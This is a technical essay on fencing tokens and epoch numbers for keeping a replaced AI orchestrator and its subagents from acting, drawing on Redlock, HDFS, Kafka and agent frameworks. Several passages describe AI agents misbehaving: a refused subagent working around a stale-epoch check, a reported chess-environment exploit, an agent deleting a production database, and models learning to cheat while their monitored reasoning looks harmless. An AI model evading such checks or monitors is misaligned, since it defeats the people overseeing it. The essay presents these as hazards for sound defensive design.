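The suggestion to generate a number for each Redlock needs more care than antirez gives it. Suppose client 1 gets the lock and freezes before it asks for its number. The lock expires, client 2 gets the lock and number 1, and then client 1 wakes and gets number 2, so the stale client has the higher number. Client 1 could check its remaining time again after getting the number, but then the order of the numbers would again depend on the clocks. The single PostgreSQL statement that issues epochs avoids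 this problem by granting the lease and the number together.

About a year later, antirez returned to generating increasing numbers with Redis. He required that no number repeat or fall below an earlier one, even during network faults, and accepted that the system may stop when clients cannot reach a majority of the servers. These requirements are close to Kleppmann's guess that issuing the tokens would probably take a consensus algorithm.

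The random token works better than Kleppmann's post suggests. Suppose the old run wrote its identifier, 41ab, into the repository, and the replacement overwrites it with 9f3c at 10:03. A's push at 10:05 depends on finding 41ab, so it fails, just as it would with epochs. The random token is weaker than an epoch if the old orchestrator resumes at 10:05 and starts new work by writing 41ab into the repository again. Nothing in the identifier marks it as older, so the repository accepts it. The old run then controls the repository again and the replacement's next write fails, although no change has been overwritten blindly.

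A random token is enough only when it doesn't matter which of two writers wins, as when two copies of the same program each add a line to a file. It does matter with an orchestrator and its replacement, because the old one is working from an outdated plan. *The Redlock Algorithm*, a page on antirez's site, says both sides of the Redlock debate agree that fencing tokens give stronger guarantees where the resource supports them, but still disagree about Redlock's timing checks.

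### Conditional writes answer a different question

Many services that don't track epochs support conditional writes. A client reads an item together with its version number and sends that number back with its change, and the service makes the change only if the number is still current. On the web, the version is often an ETag, a label that changes whenever the document does. Chubby kept both a version number and an epoch number for each file. Burrows calls them the content generation number, which rises when someone writes the file, and the lock generation number, which rises when a client takes the lock.

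Suppose the code repository supports only conditional writes. The branch was at version 41 when A began, and the replacement's write at 10:03 raised it to 42.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:05 | A pushes on condition that the version is 41, and the repository refuses |
| 10:06 | A fetches version 42 and merges its own change into it |
| 10:08 | A's tests pass on the merged code |
| 10:09 | A pushes on condition that the version is 42, and the repository accepts |

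The conditional write kept A from overwriting the replacement's work without seeing it. But A, a subagent of the old run, has still changed a branch that now belongs to the new run. The replacement may have decided against A's approach or given the task to another subagent that is about to finish it.

This can happen without A misbehaving. When Git refuses a push, it prints a message recommending fetching the latest version and trying again, and a competent coding agent will do that without asking. Under the epoch rule, the push at 10:09 fails just as the one at 10:05 did, because fetching the branch again doesn't change A's epoch.

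Epoch checks don't prevent conflicts between subagents from the same run. If the new run sends two subagents to edit the same branch, both carry epoch 8, so the repository accepts edits from both and the second can overwrite the first.

| Situation | Epoch check | Conditional write |
|---|---|---|
| A pushes its change, based on version 41 | Refuses | Refuses |
| A fetches version 42, merges and pushes again | Refuses | Accepts |
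| The new run has written only to other branches, and A pushes to an unchanged one | Refuses, if one epoch covers the whole repository | Accepts |
| Two epoch-8 subagents both start from version 42 | Accepts both | Refuses the second |

A repository needs both checks to handle all four cases. In the transaction above, the second `UPDATE` would also set `version = version + 1` and add `AND version = 42` to its condition, and the program would roll back if either statement changed no row.

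If the lock and the data are in the same store, a write can also be conditional on the lock itself. Jepsen tested this in etcd with transactions that wrote only if the writer's lock key still existed, and found that they kept updates from interfering with each other as long as each write was made entirely within one such transaction. An orchestrator can do the same if its task list is in the database that issues the epochs. The transaction locks the row that holds the current epoch, confirms that the epoch is still 7, and then writes. The epoch rises to 8 at 10:01, so the old run's writes to the task list fail from then on, even before the replacement has written anything there.

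If the repository makes both checks, it should report a version conflict and a stale epoch as different errors, because the subagent should read the branch again and retry after a conflict but stop after a stale epoch. The harness should enforce the stop, since a model that receives only "push rejected" will probably keep trying.

When a Chubby cell elects a new master, the master picks a new epoch number, rejects calls that carry the old one, and sends back the new number so that clients can continue. This is safe because the master changed and the clients' claims are still good. If A's harness did the same and resent the push with the 8 from the error message, the repository would accept it even though A's claim is no longer good.

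## How a new run shuts out the old one before it acts

At every takeover, the repository's check leaves a gap in which the old run can still push. It would accept a push from A at 10:02, because the first request numbered 8 arrives only at 10:03. *Understanding Epochs in Distributed Systems*, by dtornow225, gives the general rule that each component goes by the highest epoch it has seen, so it keeps accepting requests from the old leader until the new epoch reaches it.

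The new run can close the gap by sending its number on its own, before doing anything else. This step, sealing, makes a resource record the new epoch before the new run reads or writes anything there. In the PostgreSQL version of the repository, it takes one statement:

```sql
UPDATE fence SET epoch = 8
WHERE  resource = 'code' AND epoch <= 8;
```

If the statement changes a row, the repository refuses every request with epoch 7 from then on, including A's push at 10:02. If the network loses the reply, the replacement can send the statement again, because a stored epoch of 8 still meets the condition. If no row changes, the replacement has to stop, because either a run with a higher epoch has already sealed the repository or the row is missing.

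### Seal, then read, then write

A could still push in the second or two between the grant of epoch 8 and the seal. That push does no harm as long as the replacement starts reading the repository only after the seal has committed, since an earlier read may return older data. Any request with epoch 7 either takes effect before the seal, in which case the replacement sees the result, or fails. This includes a push that is in progress when the seal arrives, because A's transaction locks the row in the `fence` table until it commits, and the seal has to wait for it.

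A new run has to read what work there is, and it can do so before or after shutting out the old run. The table compares the two orders, with A pushing at 10:02.

| Time | Replacement reads first | Replacement seals first |
|---|---|---|
| 10:01:10 | Reads the branch, finds A's task undone, starts subagent D on it | Seals the repository, reads the branch, finds A's task undone, starts subagent D on it |
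| 10:02 | Repository accepts A's push | Repository refuses A's push |
| 10:03 | Replacement's first write raises the stored epoch to 8 | Replacement makes its first write |
| 10:30 | D pushes a second version of a change that the branch already has | D pushes the only version |

In the read-first column, the repository applied its rule at every step. A conditional write would at least detect at 10:30 that the branch had changed since D began, but by then D would have spent half an hour on work that A had already done. Version numbers don't help when the new run reads one resource and acts on another. If it reads the task list, finds no confirmation for C's order, and orders again, the supplier has no version to compare.

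Some systems fence the log automatically, so a new owner is less likely to forget to do it. Apache BookKeeper stores logs for other programs, typically a primary server and a backup that reads the log before taking over. If the primary is only cut off or paused, both may end up serving requests. Apache BookKeeper's *Add Fencing to Bookkeeper* therefore has the system fence a log whenever a program opens it, after which the old primary's writes return an error. In Apache's design notes for a log service, the new owner also marks the old owner's last segment of the log complete after fencing and repairing it, then writes only to a new segment.

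### Promises from a majority of JournalNodes

The Hadoop Distributed File System (HDFS) follows the same order with a record that is copied across several machines. One server, the NameNode, keeps the directory of all files, and another stands by to replace it. The active NameNode writes each change to a journal on three or more machines called JournalNodes, and a change counts once a majority of them have stored it.

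Cloudera's *Quorum-based Journaling in CDH4.1* (2012) describes how the journal shuts out an old NameNode, and Todd Lipcon, who designed the protocol, filled in details when reviewers questioned him. A takeover goes as follows:

1. The new NameNode generates an epoch number higher than any earlier one.
2. It sends the number to all the JournalNodes. Each records it as its promised epoch and refuses requests with a lower number from then on.
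3. If a majority have promised, the new NameNode continues. Otherwise it gives up and shuts down.
4. It reads the end of the journal from a majority and repairs any differences between the copies.
5. It starts writing.

Suppose JournalNodes 1 and 2 promise epoch 8 while the new NameNode can't reach the third. The old NameNode, still at epoch 7, can write to the third, but one out of three isn't a majority, so the change isn't committed. Any majority must include 1 or 2, and both reject the old NameNode's writes. When the third is reachable again, the first request it receives with epoch 8 raises its promised epoch too.

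A reviewer asked what happens if a JournalNode joins with an empty disk, since it could help form a majority with no record of earlier promises. Lipcon answered that an empty JournalNode returns an error when a NameNode requests a promise, until an administrator sets it up. A code repository that has lost its `fence` row should likewise reject every run until an operator restores the number.

The repair in step 4 is complicated because the new NameNode can also crash. In Lipcon's example, the copies of the journal on machines 1, 2 and 3 end at transactions 150, 153 and 125. The first NameNode to attempt recovery reaches only machines 1 and 3, and both accept 150 as the end of the journal. It crashes after machine 3 has closed its copy at 150 but before machine 1 has. The next NameNode reaches only machines 1 and 2. It chooses 150 because machine 1 has stored the earlier decision together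 with its epoch. If it chose the longest copy instead, it would close the journal at 153, and machine 3 would permanently disagree. Transactions 151 to 153 were never committed, because only machine 2 had them.

An orchestrator faces the same problem after it seals. It may decide to drop A's half-finished change, delete part of it, and crash. If it recorded the decision before acting, the run at epoch 9 can finish the deletion. Otherwise, that run may find the remaining part and decide to keep it.

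HDFS also uses a lock in ZooKeeper to choose which NameNode should be active. Lipcon explains that the lock isn't enough by itself because it can't be tied to anything except ZooKeeper's own data. A reviewer worried that a NameNode without the lock could still send a higher epoch and interrupt the rightful one, and Lipcon agreed that this deserved a separate discussion. A run that can seal can also shut out a healthy run, which is a good reason for the PostgreSQL statement to grant the epoch only together with the lease.

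Cloudera spent more than half of the development time testing the design. It injected random faults that developers could replay from a stored seed and ran millions of simulated failovers. The tests exposed several bugs.

Sealing stops the old holder from writing but not from giving out outdated information. According to Apache Hadoop's *HDFS High Availability Using the Quorum Journal Manager*, the old NameNode can keep answering read requests with outdated data until it tries to write and shuts down. The guide therefore still recommends trying to kill it, for instance by logging in remotely and ending the process. An old orchestrator could similarly mislead a user by reporting on tasks that its replacement has cancelled.

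### A Kafka producer that restarts under its own name

The closest established case to a restarted orchestrator is a Kafka producer, a program that sends messages to Kafka. Kafka appends the messages to logs called partitions, and programs called consumers read them. The application gives its producer a transactional ID that stays the same across restarts. The proposal that introduced the scheme, *KIP-98 Exactly Once Delivery and Transactional Messaging* (Gustafson, Junqueira and colleagues), pairs this ID with an internal producer ID and an epoch.

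A producer can group messages to several partitions into a transaction, so that either all of them count or none do. To commit, a server called the transaction coordinator writes its decision to its own log, then writes a marker into every partition involved, and finally records that the transaction is complete.

Suppose the epoch-7 orchestrator hands out work through Kafka. It is sending five task assignments as one transaction and freezes after the third. The replacement starts with the same transactional ID and has to call a function named `initTransactions` before it can send anything in a transaction:

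1. The replacement finds the coordinator responsible for its transactional ID and sends it the ID.
2. The coordinator looks up the producer ID and raises the epoch from 7 to 8. The old orchestrator can no longer add to its transaction or commit it.
3. The coordinator settles the open transaction. Here the old orchestrator never asked to commit, so the coordinator aborts it. If the coordinator had already logged a decision to commit, it would finish the commit instead.
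4. The coordinator returns the producer ID and epoch 8, and the replacement can begin its first transaction.

The call doesn't return until the coordinator has finished step 3. Apache Kafka's *KIP-447 Producer scalability for exactly once semantics* describes the function's purpose as completing unfinished transactions before any new processing. The coordinator also has to raise the epoch before it completes any of them. If it aborted the old orchestrator's transaction first, the old orchestrator could resume and open another one before the epoch rose.

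When the old orchestrator resumes at 10:05 and tries to send its fourth assignment, Kafka refuses it with an error reserved for this case. The first three assignments are still in the partitions, followed by a marker that makes consumers set to read committed messages discard them. The repository can't discard earlier work this way, so a refused second push leaves half a change on the branch. In the proposal, however, the default setting delivers every message, so a subagent that uses it may have started on one of the three tasks before the old orchestrator froze.

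Kafka doesn't use a lease for this, so whichever process calls `initTransactions` last gets the highest epoch, even if its predecessor is healthy. If the supervising software starts two replacements by mistake, the second shuts out the first. If it also restarts any process that exits with an error, the first comes back with a higher epoch and shuts out the second, and the cycle repeats. A process that receives the fencing error should therefore exit in a way that doesn't trigger a restart. Calling `initTransactions` also requires write permission on the transactional ID, and an orchestrator's subagents shouldn't have it.

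The transaction time limits suit ordinary programs better than agents. By default, the coordinator aborts a transaction after 60 seconds without an update from the producer, and servers allow at most 15 minutes unless an administrator changes the limit. While a transaction is open, consumers that read only committed messages cannot read past it. An orchestrator should therefore get the model's answer before opening a transaction to send the assignments.

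### When one epoch per restart was too coarse

Kafka originally raised a producer's epoch when the producer restarted but not between transactions, so it could accept late messages from a producer that had never been replaced. Apache Kafka's *KIP-890 Transactions Server Side Defense* describes how a message can get stuck in the network and arrive after its transaction has aborted, with an epoch that is still valid. If no other transaction is open, the message leaves Kafka with a transaction that never ends, and consumers of committed messages can't read past it. If another transaction has started, the message can become part of it.

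The solution was to raise the epoch after every commit or abort. In the example below, the replacement sends assignment X, gives up on it, and sends assignment Y instead.

| Event | One epoch per restart | One epoch per transaction |
|---|---|---|
| The replacement sends X, and the network delays it | Epoch 8 | Epoch 8 |
| The coordinator aborts the transaction | Stays at 8 | Rises to 9 |
| The replacement opens a transaction and sends Y | Epoch 8 | Epoch 9 |
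| X arrives, carrying an 8 | Kafka accepts X into the new transaction | Kafka refuses X |
| The replacement commits | Subagents receive X and Y | Subagents receive Y |

According to Apache Kafka's *Transaction Protocol*, Kafka has raised the producer's epoch with every transaction by default since version 4.0, provided that both the server and the producer support it. A late or duplicate marker for the end of an earlier transaction also used to look like one for the current transaction. Apache Kafka's *KIP-1228 Add Transaction Version to WriteTxnMarkersRequest*, an accepted proposal, uses the per-transaction epochs to tell them apart.

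A minor drawback of raising the epoch so often is that it can run out. Kafka stores the epoch as a signed 16-bit integer, so the highest value is 32,767, and a producer that commits once a second would reach it in about nine hours. Kafka then assigns a new producer ID and restarts the epoch from zero.

An orchestrator with one epoch per run has the same weakness as the old Kafka design. Jarmak's attempt identifiers address it, and Kafka's history is a reason to add them from the start.

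KIP-890 also covers a case in which the server loses its record of having shut out an old instance. Instance A of a program that copies data gets as far as item 4, and then instance B replaces it and copies item 5. Both go idle for so long that Kafka deletes its record of their transactional ID, which in the original design takes seven days by default. A then resumes and tries to copy item 5, which is next by its own count. If Kafka gave A a new identity, A would copy item 5 a second time. The proposal therefore makes the error for an unknown ID fatal, so that A has to restart and check what has already been copied. An agent that waits two weeks for human approval could outlast a seven-day record, so a resource that deletes old epochs should treat any epoch it has no record of as stale.

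### Leader election without fencing

Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs on a cluster of machines, has a library for choosing one leader among several copies of a program. Developers could use it to keep a single orchestrator in charge, but the documentation, Kubernetes' *leaderelection* (2024), warns that the library "does not guarantee that only one client is acting as a leader". Debian's copy of the source code, *leaderelection.go*, carries the same disclaimer.

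The library relies on a lease with a safety margin. By default, a leader gives up after failing to renew for 10 seconds, while the other candidates wait 15 seconds before taking over. Each machine measures these times on its own clock, so the clocks can show different times, but the default margin is only enough if no clock runs more than about 1.5 times as fast as another. The margin doesn't protect against a leader that freezes for 20 seconds and then sends a request it had already prepared.

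An optional setting that releases the lease at shutdown, so that a successor needn't wait, is especially risky for orchestrators. Kubernetes warns developers that all the code the lease protects must finish first, or two processes may act at once. For an orchestrator, that code includes its subagents. If an operator shuts down the epoch-7 orchestrator for an update while A is still editing, the orchestrator can release its lease normally and leave A running as a stale worker, even though nothing has crashed.

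The election library can still choose which copy of the orchestrator starts, as long as that copy then claims an epoch from the database and seals the resources. If a copy wins the election, freezes, and wakes after another has taken over, it will find a live lease in the database row and will not get an epoch number.

### Two writers in one session history

The first resource a new orchestrator reads is usually its own session history, the record of messages, model answers and tool results that the harness saves and sends back to the model at each turn. A replacement that restores the session shares this history with its predecessor, which may still be writing to it. This sharing is easy to overlook because the history seems to belong to one agent.

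Suppose the old orchestrator's model call returns at 10:05 with a plan to rewrite the payment module, and its harness appends the plan to the history. The replacement has been following a different plan since 10:01. On the replacement's next turn, its harness may load the whole history. Nothing in the text marks the payment plan as someone else's, so the model will read it as its own decision and may well start carrying it out.

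If the history is in the database that issues the epochs, each append can depend on the current epoch, as with a task list kept there:

```sql
INSERT INTO history (session, seq, epoch, entry)
SELECT 'release-42', 118, 7, 'plan: rewrite payments'
FROM   authority
WHERE  role = 'release-orchestrator' AND epoch = 7
FOR SHARE;
```

`FOR SHARE` keeps the epoch from changing until the insert commits. The old orchestrator's insert adds no rows, and its harness should stop. The new run sealed the history when it claimed epoch 8, so no separate seal is necessary. Requiring each `seq` to be unique within a session also catches two writers in the same run, which van Dongen notes can happen when a user clicks the send button twice.

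According to Van Dongen, LangGraph (a popular framework for building agents), Google ADK and Mastra save checkpoints but leave locking and fencing to the developer. She recommends numbering each attempt and keeping the history in a log that rejects entries from superseded attempts, and says that the product made by her employer, Restate, does this. Her post gives no protocol or test results for Restate's fencing.

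*Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) independently tested LangGraph 1.2.9 with scripted workflows that made no model calls. Each workflow paused for a human decision, which released an action that should happen only once. When several processes resumed the same paused workflow at the same time, every process performed the action in 36 of 40 test settings, and at least 93.3 percent did in the other four. Two processes on separate machines duplicated the action in all ten trials.

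The window for this grew with the running time of the step behind the decision. That is a problem for agents, because such a step may include a model call lasting minutes. Khan also killed the process and found that LangGraph repeated work it had already recorded as complete, although it did not do so after an ordinary pause for human input. So the checkpoints preserve an agent's state across a pause, but they don't keep a second process out. Khan is keeping the code private until publication, so for now these figures depend on one author's tests.

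Khan's repair has each process claim the decision in the shared store before any step runs. The store accepts one claim and refuses the rest. This is the same idea as claiming an epoch in a single statement, and it picks a winner among processes that start together. It doesn't handle a winner that later freezes and is replaced. That case still requires an epoch check on every later write.

*No Agent Left Behind* (Vasilcoi, 2026) describes moving a company's legal-review agents to Temporal, a system for running long programs that survive restarts. Temporal records every step in a history, so a resumed agent gets the recorded results back, including those of expensive model calls, instead of running the steps again. If a worker stops sending heartbeats, Temporal detects this in about a minute and continues the work on another machine. Vasilcoi's account covers recovery but not a worker that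 was only cut off and then returns. A team that depends on Temporal or Restate to refuse such a worker can test this by freezing one until its replacement has started, waking it, and checking the history for entries it made after waking.

A fenced history can also block some of the old orchestrator's actions. If the harness appends each tool call to the history before running it, and runs it only when the append succeeds, the old orchestrator's plan at 10:05 never reaches a tool. If the harness runs the tool first and records the result afterwards, the append fails only after the action is done. Even when the append comes first, the process can freeze between the append and the tool call, so the resource that the tool changes still has to check the epoch.

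## How the number travels through a tree of subagents

The epoch-7 orchestrator gives its number to its three subagents, A, B and C, so all their requests carry a 7. This is enough to tell the old run from the new one. But the number cannot distinguish one try at a task from another, a repeated request from the original, or a subagent from the subagents it starts.

### Several identities in one request

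Jarmak constructs a case in which nobody replaces the orchestrator and an epoch check accepts two pull requests (proposals to merge a change) for the same change. A worker opens the first and dies before the task list records it, so the scheduling program starts another attempt, which opens the second.

Jarmak's remedy is to give separate names to things that such systems often treat as one. The task is what should happen once. The ownership epoch marks which assignment of the task may write. An attempt is one worker's try under that epoch, and an effect is one intended change in the outside world, such as opening a particular pull request. The evidence also gets separate names, for the state of the code the worker started from, the version it produced, and the test run that checked that version.

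In the running example, every task takes its epoch from the orchestrator, so A's is 7. Suppose A's first try hung at 09:40 and the orchestrator started a second. A's push at 10:05 could then carry this record:

```json
{
  "task":         "checkout-rework",
  "epoch":        7,
  "attempt":      2,
  "effect":       "checkout-rework/push-1",
  "input_state":  "checkout@41",
  "artifact":     "b41c",
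  "verification": "tests-0093"
}
```

| Field | Error it catches |
|---|---|
| `task` | The scheduler treats a retry as a new job, and two workers do it |
| `epoch` | A subagent of a replaced run pushes its change |
| `attempt` | A's first try wakes up and overwrites the work of the second |
| `effect` | A repeats a push because the reply to it got lost |
| `input_state` | A's change starts from a version of the branch that another worker has since replaced |
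| `artifact`, `verification` | The tests passed, but on an earlier version of the change |

If attempts have numbers, the repository can compare epoch and attempt together, with the epoch first, so (7, 1) is older than (7, 2), which is older than (8, 1). PostgreSQL can do this in one condition, `(epoch, attempt) <= (7, 2)`. The repository then needs a row for each task, because attempt numbers from different tasks can't be meaningfully compared.

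The identities change at different moments:

| Event | Task | Epoch | Attempt | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's harness crashes, and the orchestrator retries the task | Same | 7 | 3 | Same |
| The new run gives the task to subagent D | Same | 8 | 1 | Same |
| D pushes a correction after a review | Same | 8 | 1 | New |

The effect should keep its name when the epoch and the attempt change. If C's order were named "order, epoch 7", a retry by the new run would look like a different order. Jarmak distinguishes the effect from an idempotency key, the identifier a service uses to recognize a repeated request. The key is one way to pass the effect's identity to a service that supports such keys.

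### What a current epoch earns

The repository applies Jarmak's rule for write authority to A's push at 10:05. The resource has to enforce this rule because the scheduler relies on information about which workers are alive, and a pause or a network fault makes that information wrong.

A current number isn't enough to get a change accepted. If D pushes with an 8, the repository should still check the version, the tests and D's permissions, as it would for any other change. In Jarmak's words, holding the current epoch confers "the right to be evaluated, not a presumption of correctness". Similarly, a subagent's claim that it has finished only makes its output ready for checking, and the task is complete only when independent evidence confirms the work.

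The evidence can be unreliable too. Jarmak cites a study by Ge and Zhang of 1,960 open-source Java projects, in which developers reran 3.2 percent of builds on unchanged code, and about two thirds of those reruns were of builds whose outcome changed. The two-thirds figure covers only builds that somebody doubted enough to rerun. Jarmak therefore allows a third verdict besides accepted and rejected. A check is indeterminate if nobody can show that it ran on the right version, and the remedy is to repeat it.

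The subagent should fix its code after a failed test, and the harness should rerun an indeterminate one. Neither result requires the subagent to stop, whereas a stale epoch does.

### When a subagent has subagents

Large jobs sometimes need a middle layer of agents. Jarmak describes hierarchies in which lead agents coordinate their own workers and pass summaries upward. This reduces the number of messages but can lose information. Suppose A starts two subagents, A1 to write the payment form and A2 to write its tests. A is now both a subagent and an orchestrator, and its harness can crash while the main orchestrator is healthy.

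If every agent in the tree carries only the main orchestrator's number, the repository can't detect A's restart, because the old A1 and any worker that the restarted A puts on the same job both carry a 7.

If A1 carries only a number for its own task, the restarted A has to raise that number, which requires knowing that the task exists. This is less safe to assume for agents than for ordinary software, because a model may divide the work differently the second time. For example, "payment-form" might become "card-entry" and "address-entry" after the restart, and the restarted A would not raise the number for "payment-form".

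Each layer that can restart on its own therefore needs its own counter, and a request has to carry the numbers of all the layers above the worker. In the table below, A's counter is 3 and A1's is 1, and each later row differs from the first by a single change.

| Event | Orchestrator | A | A1 | What becomes stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restart | 7 | 3 | 1 | Nothing |
| A gives A1's task to another worker | 7 | 3 | 2 | The old A1 |
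| A restarts | 7 | 4 | 1 | The old A, A1 and A2 |
| The orchestrator restarts | 8 | 3 | 1 | Every agent in the tree |

A restart changes one number and makes everything below it stale. A1's own number stays at 1 when A restarts, but its requests still carry a 3 for A and fail on that. If the resource is in the database that issues the epochs, it can check the whole chain in the transaction that makes the change:

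```sql
BEGIN;
SELECT a.role
FROM   authority a
JOIN   (VALUES ('release-orchestrator', 7),
               ('checkout-rework',      3),
               ('payment-form',         1)) AS chain(role, epoch)
  ON   a.role = chain.role AND a.epoch = chain.epoch
FOR SHARE OF a;
-- fewer than 3 rows: ROLLBACK and report a stale epoch
-- otherwise make the change here
COMMIT;
```

`FOR SHARE` works here as it does for the session history, but it also blocks lease renewals on all three rows, so the transaction should be short and never include a model call. The program must get the chain's length, three entries, from a source other than the request. Otherwise a worker could leave out A's number and pass with the other two.

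The checks take little computing power. An orchestrator with 20 subagents, each with five subagents of its own, has 120 agents below it. If each of them writes once every 30 seconds, the database handles four checks and reads at most 12 rows a second. The bigger drawback is that no agent in the tree can write while the database is down.

A resource outside the database can instead store the highest number it has received for each layer and apply the usual rule to every entry. This avoids a call to the database, but the restarted A has to seal every resource its subagents could write to, including those A never uses itself.

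With a chain, restarting a middle agent affects only the five subagents below it. A single number for the whole tree, raised whenever any layer restarts, would be simpler, but in the tree of 120 the same restart would also make 114 unrelated agents stale (the 19 other middle agents and their 95 subagents).

Checking the full chain is still stricter than checking only task epochs, because an orchestrator restart then stops the whole tree at once instead of letting A, B and C continue. A team could reasonably check the full chain for payments and the main branch, and only the worker's own task epoch for private branches and notes.

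### Refusing commands from an old parent

An old run can get past checks at the resource by sending commands to a worker that the new run has adopted. Suppose the new run finds A at 10:02 and, rather than start the work again, adopts it and gives it epoch 8. At 10:05 the old orchestrator wakes up and tells A to delete the old payment code. If A obeys, the repository accepts the deletion because A's push carries epoch 8.

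A's harness can prevent this with the rule that the repository uses. It remembers the highest epoch that its parent has used, and treats each incoming message according to its number:

1. If the number is lower, the harness keeps the message out of the model's conversation and tells the sender that another run has replaced it.
2. If the number is the same, the harness passes the message on.
3. If the number is higher, the harness confirms with the database that the epoch exists, stores it, and then passes the message on.

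Without the confirmation in step 3, any program that can message A could claim to be epoch 9 and take over A. The harness also has to store the number where a restored checkpoint won't reset it. It should discard an old message before the model reads it, rather than label it with a warning, because the model may act on anything in its conversation.

Until the new run contacts A, the harness has received no number higher than 7, so A keeps obeying the old orchestrator. The damage is limited because A's requests also carry a 7, and any resource the new run has sealed will reject them.

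Commands to stop need different treatment. An orchestrator may cancel its subagents as it shuts down, and if the old run's cancellation arrives late, it would end the work A is doing for the new run. The harness could pause A and ask the current parent whether to continue. If a person tells A to stop, the harness should obey without checking any epoch, because epochs are only for ordering an orchestrator's runs and an unnecessary stop does far less harm than ignoring a necessary one.

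A command can also come from the right parent but reach the wrong instance of the subagent. Suppose the orchestrator queues "push the change you just tested" for A, and A's harness crashes before delivery. The restarted A has tested nothing. *Gateway Queue And Recovery*, the documentation of a gateway for terminal agents, describes a guard against this. The gateway stores incoming requests in a durable queue and raises an epoch whenever it finds a different instance of the agent behind it. It keeps requests it accepted for the old instance but does not replay them to the new one, and it reports that somebody has to reconcile the two first.

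The gateway also merges some queued commands, such as several interrupts in a row, but never across epochs. Its epoch number counts instances of the agent that receives the commands. To cover both cases, a command needs the sender's epoch and the epoch of the intended receiving instance.

### Why the model should not handle the number

If the epoch were given to the model as a line in A's instructions, such as "your epoch is 7", with a request to include it in every call, it would be ordinary text. The model could leave it out, replace it with a number copied from elsewhere, or update it.

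A model is likely to leave the number out on a long task, especially after the harness has shortened the conversation to save space. Jarmak reports that in 199 recorded runs of coding agents, the models said 65 times that they meant to find references in the code, but never followed this by using the tool built for that purpose. Attaching a number is a different task, so this result is only a warning that a model may intend to attach the number and still not do it.

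Copying can happen whenever A reads something the new run wrote that contains an 8, such as a log entry or a shared history. Updating is the most harmful of the three because it looks like competent troubleshooting. After a refusal, A looks up the current epoch and resends the push with an 8, which defeats the check just as a harness does when it reuses the number from an error message.

The harness should therefore add the record after the model has produced the tool call. The parent's harness gives the number directly to the child's harness, and neither puts it in a file or an environment variable that the model's shell commands can read. The subagent must also have no other way to reach the resource. If A can run shell commands and finds a stored password for the repository, it can push without the harness. Keeping the password in a gateway that runs outside A's environment prevents this.

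Where requests pass through programs the team doesn't control, a signed credential does the same job. The service that issues epochs signs a short record containing the worker's identity, its chain of numbers, the resources it may use and an expiry time. If a model changes the 7 to an 8, the signature no longer verifies. But the signature on a 7 stays valid after epoch 8 begins, so the resource still has to compare the number with the highest it has stored. The service should also tie the credential to a secret only the worker's harness holds, or A could copy another worker's entire credential.

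This matters more as agents keep more state between sessions. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with persistent state, warns that a stored credential can give access long after the user meant it to lapse. It adds that nothing in a language-model agent itself stops an expired permission from authorizing a tool call. The survey lists "scope non-expansion" among the properties that such state should keep. In a tree, this would mean that A1's credential never permits more than A's.

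The service should also issue a credential for a new subagent only if the parent's whole chain is current. An orchestrator that resumes after being replaced could then still start subagents, but they couldn't write to anything that checks credentials.

### What a refused subagent should do

Ordinary software, such as a Kafka producer or an HDFS NameNode, usually treats this refusal as fatal because a programmer decided that in advance. A subagent receives the refusal as tool output, and the model chooses the next step while still trying to finish its task.

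A model may well treat the refusal as another fault to work around. Jarmak mentions a report of a reasoning model that exploited its chess environment when ordinary play could not succeed. The case doesn't involve epochs or show how often models do this, but a refused push also leaves a subagent with a goal and no ordinary way to reach it. A could open a pull request from another account, log in to the server and edit the files there, or ask a subagent with a current epoch to push for it. All of these would put the old run's work where the new run is in charge.

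So the harness should act before the model sees the refusal:

1. It blocks A's tools and tells the harnesses of A1 and A2 to do the same.
2. It saves A's working copy under a name that only this attempt uses.
3. It writes a report to a fixed place for the task.
4. It lets the model write a handover note, in one last call without tools.
5. It exits with a status that means "replaced".

Saving the work is also a write, so the repository may reject it for the same reason it rejected the push. The harness needs a place where workers from old epochs can write but cannot overwrite anything, such as a new branch named `stale/checkout-rework/7-2`. This fits Jarmak's scheme, in which a worker may save commits, logs and private references but cannot make them official by itself. The new run decides later whether any of the saved work is useful.

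The report cannot simply go to A's parent, because the new run may have replaced that process. Jarmak's list of what a system should record about every important step suits this report well: the task, the attempt, who acted, the starting state, the epoch, the requested change, the response, and the resulting state. The report should also list any effects that A completed before the refusal, since the new run may have no record of them.

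The last call should open with a message telling the model that another worker has the task and that it can finish its part by writing a handover note. An error code with an 8 in it could prompt the model to try again.

The separate exit status matters because supervising software often retries after a failure. Jarmak describes a system at Vercel, a web hosting company, whose runs end as success, flawed, blocked or manual, and only a success ships. A stale subagent needs its own label in such a list, with a rule that nothing restarts it. Without that rule, software could restart refused subagents until a push goes through, and it would tend to end up with one that got around the check. Jarmak warns of a similar problem with monitors, where repeating a run until the monitor raises no alarm favors runs that evade it.

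Blocking the tools works only if the harness controls everything the subagent can reach. In spring 2026, according to a self-reported account that Jarmak retells, an agent deleted a company's production database in nine seconds. The company could not recover the backups because the same credentials reached those too. If A holds a password that works outside the gateway, closing the gateway does not stop A from using it, so the team has to revoke the password.

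If a harness can record the model's visible reasoning, a second model can check it for plans to get around a refusal. Jarmak cites a study by Baker and colleagues in which this monitoring caught cheating on coding tasks substantially better than watching the actions alone. But under strong training pressure against the monitor, the models learned to cheat while their reasoning looked harmless.

### What developers tell their models about a parent's authority

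Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the values and behavior the company wants from its Claude models, also covers whose instructions they should follow. It distinguishes operators, who build products on the model, from users, who talk to it. When one Claude directs others, the orchestrator counts as operator, user or both for each subagent. What the subagents send back counts as information, and the orchestrator need not obey any instructions in it.

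These roles depend on a party's place in the conversation. At 10:05, the old and new orchestrators have the same place relative to A, and the passage on subagents doesn't cover when an orchestrator's authority ends. Anthropic says it will probably give more detailed guidance for settings with several agents.

Under the constitution, Claude should be wary of text in a user's message that claims to come from the operator, but it can be less wary if the text asks for more caution. By that reasoning, a subagent should doubt an unverified message that begins "I am your new orchestrator, push now" and could more readily follow one that tells it to pause.

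OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command made up of the Model Spec (the company's published rules for model behavior) and the applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. Ranking instructions by source cannot distinguish the two orchestrators, because both pass on the wishes of the same developer and user. If that developer wants the old orchestrator's authority to end at 10:01, the harness and the shared resources have to enforce it.

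## What to do with results from an earlier run

B's report arrives at 10:20, marked epoch 7, 19 minutes after the replacement orchestrator took over. Suppose the epoch-7 orchestrator had asked B which payment library the new checkout should use, and B has read the code and the documentation and known bugs of four libraries. If the harness treated the report the way the repository treats A's push, it would reject the report because of its epoch number.

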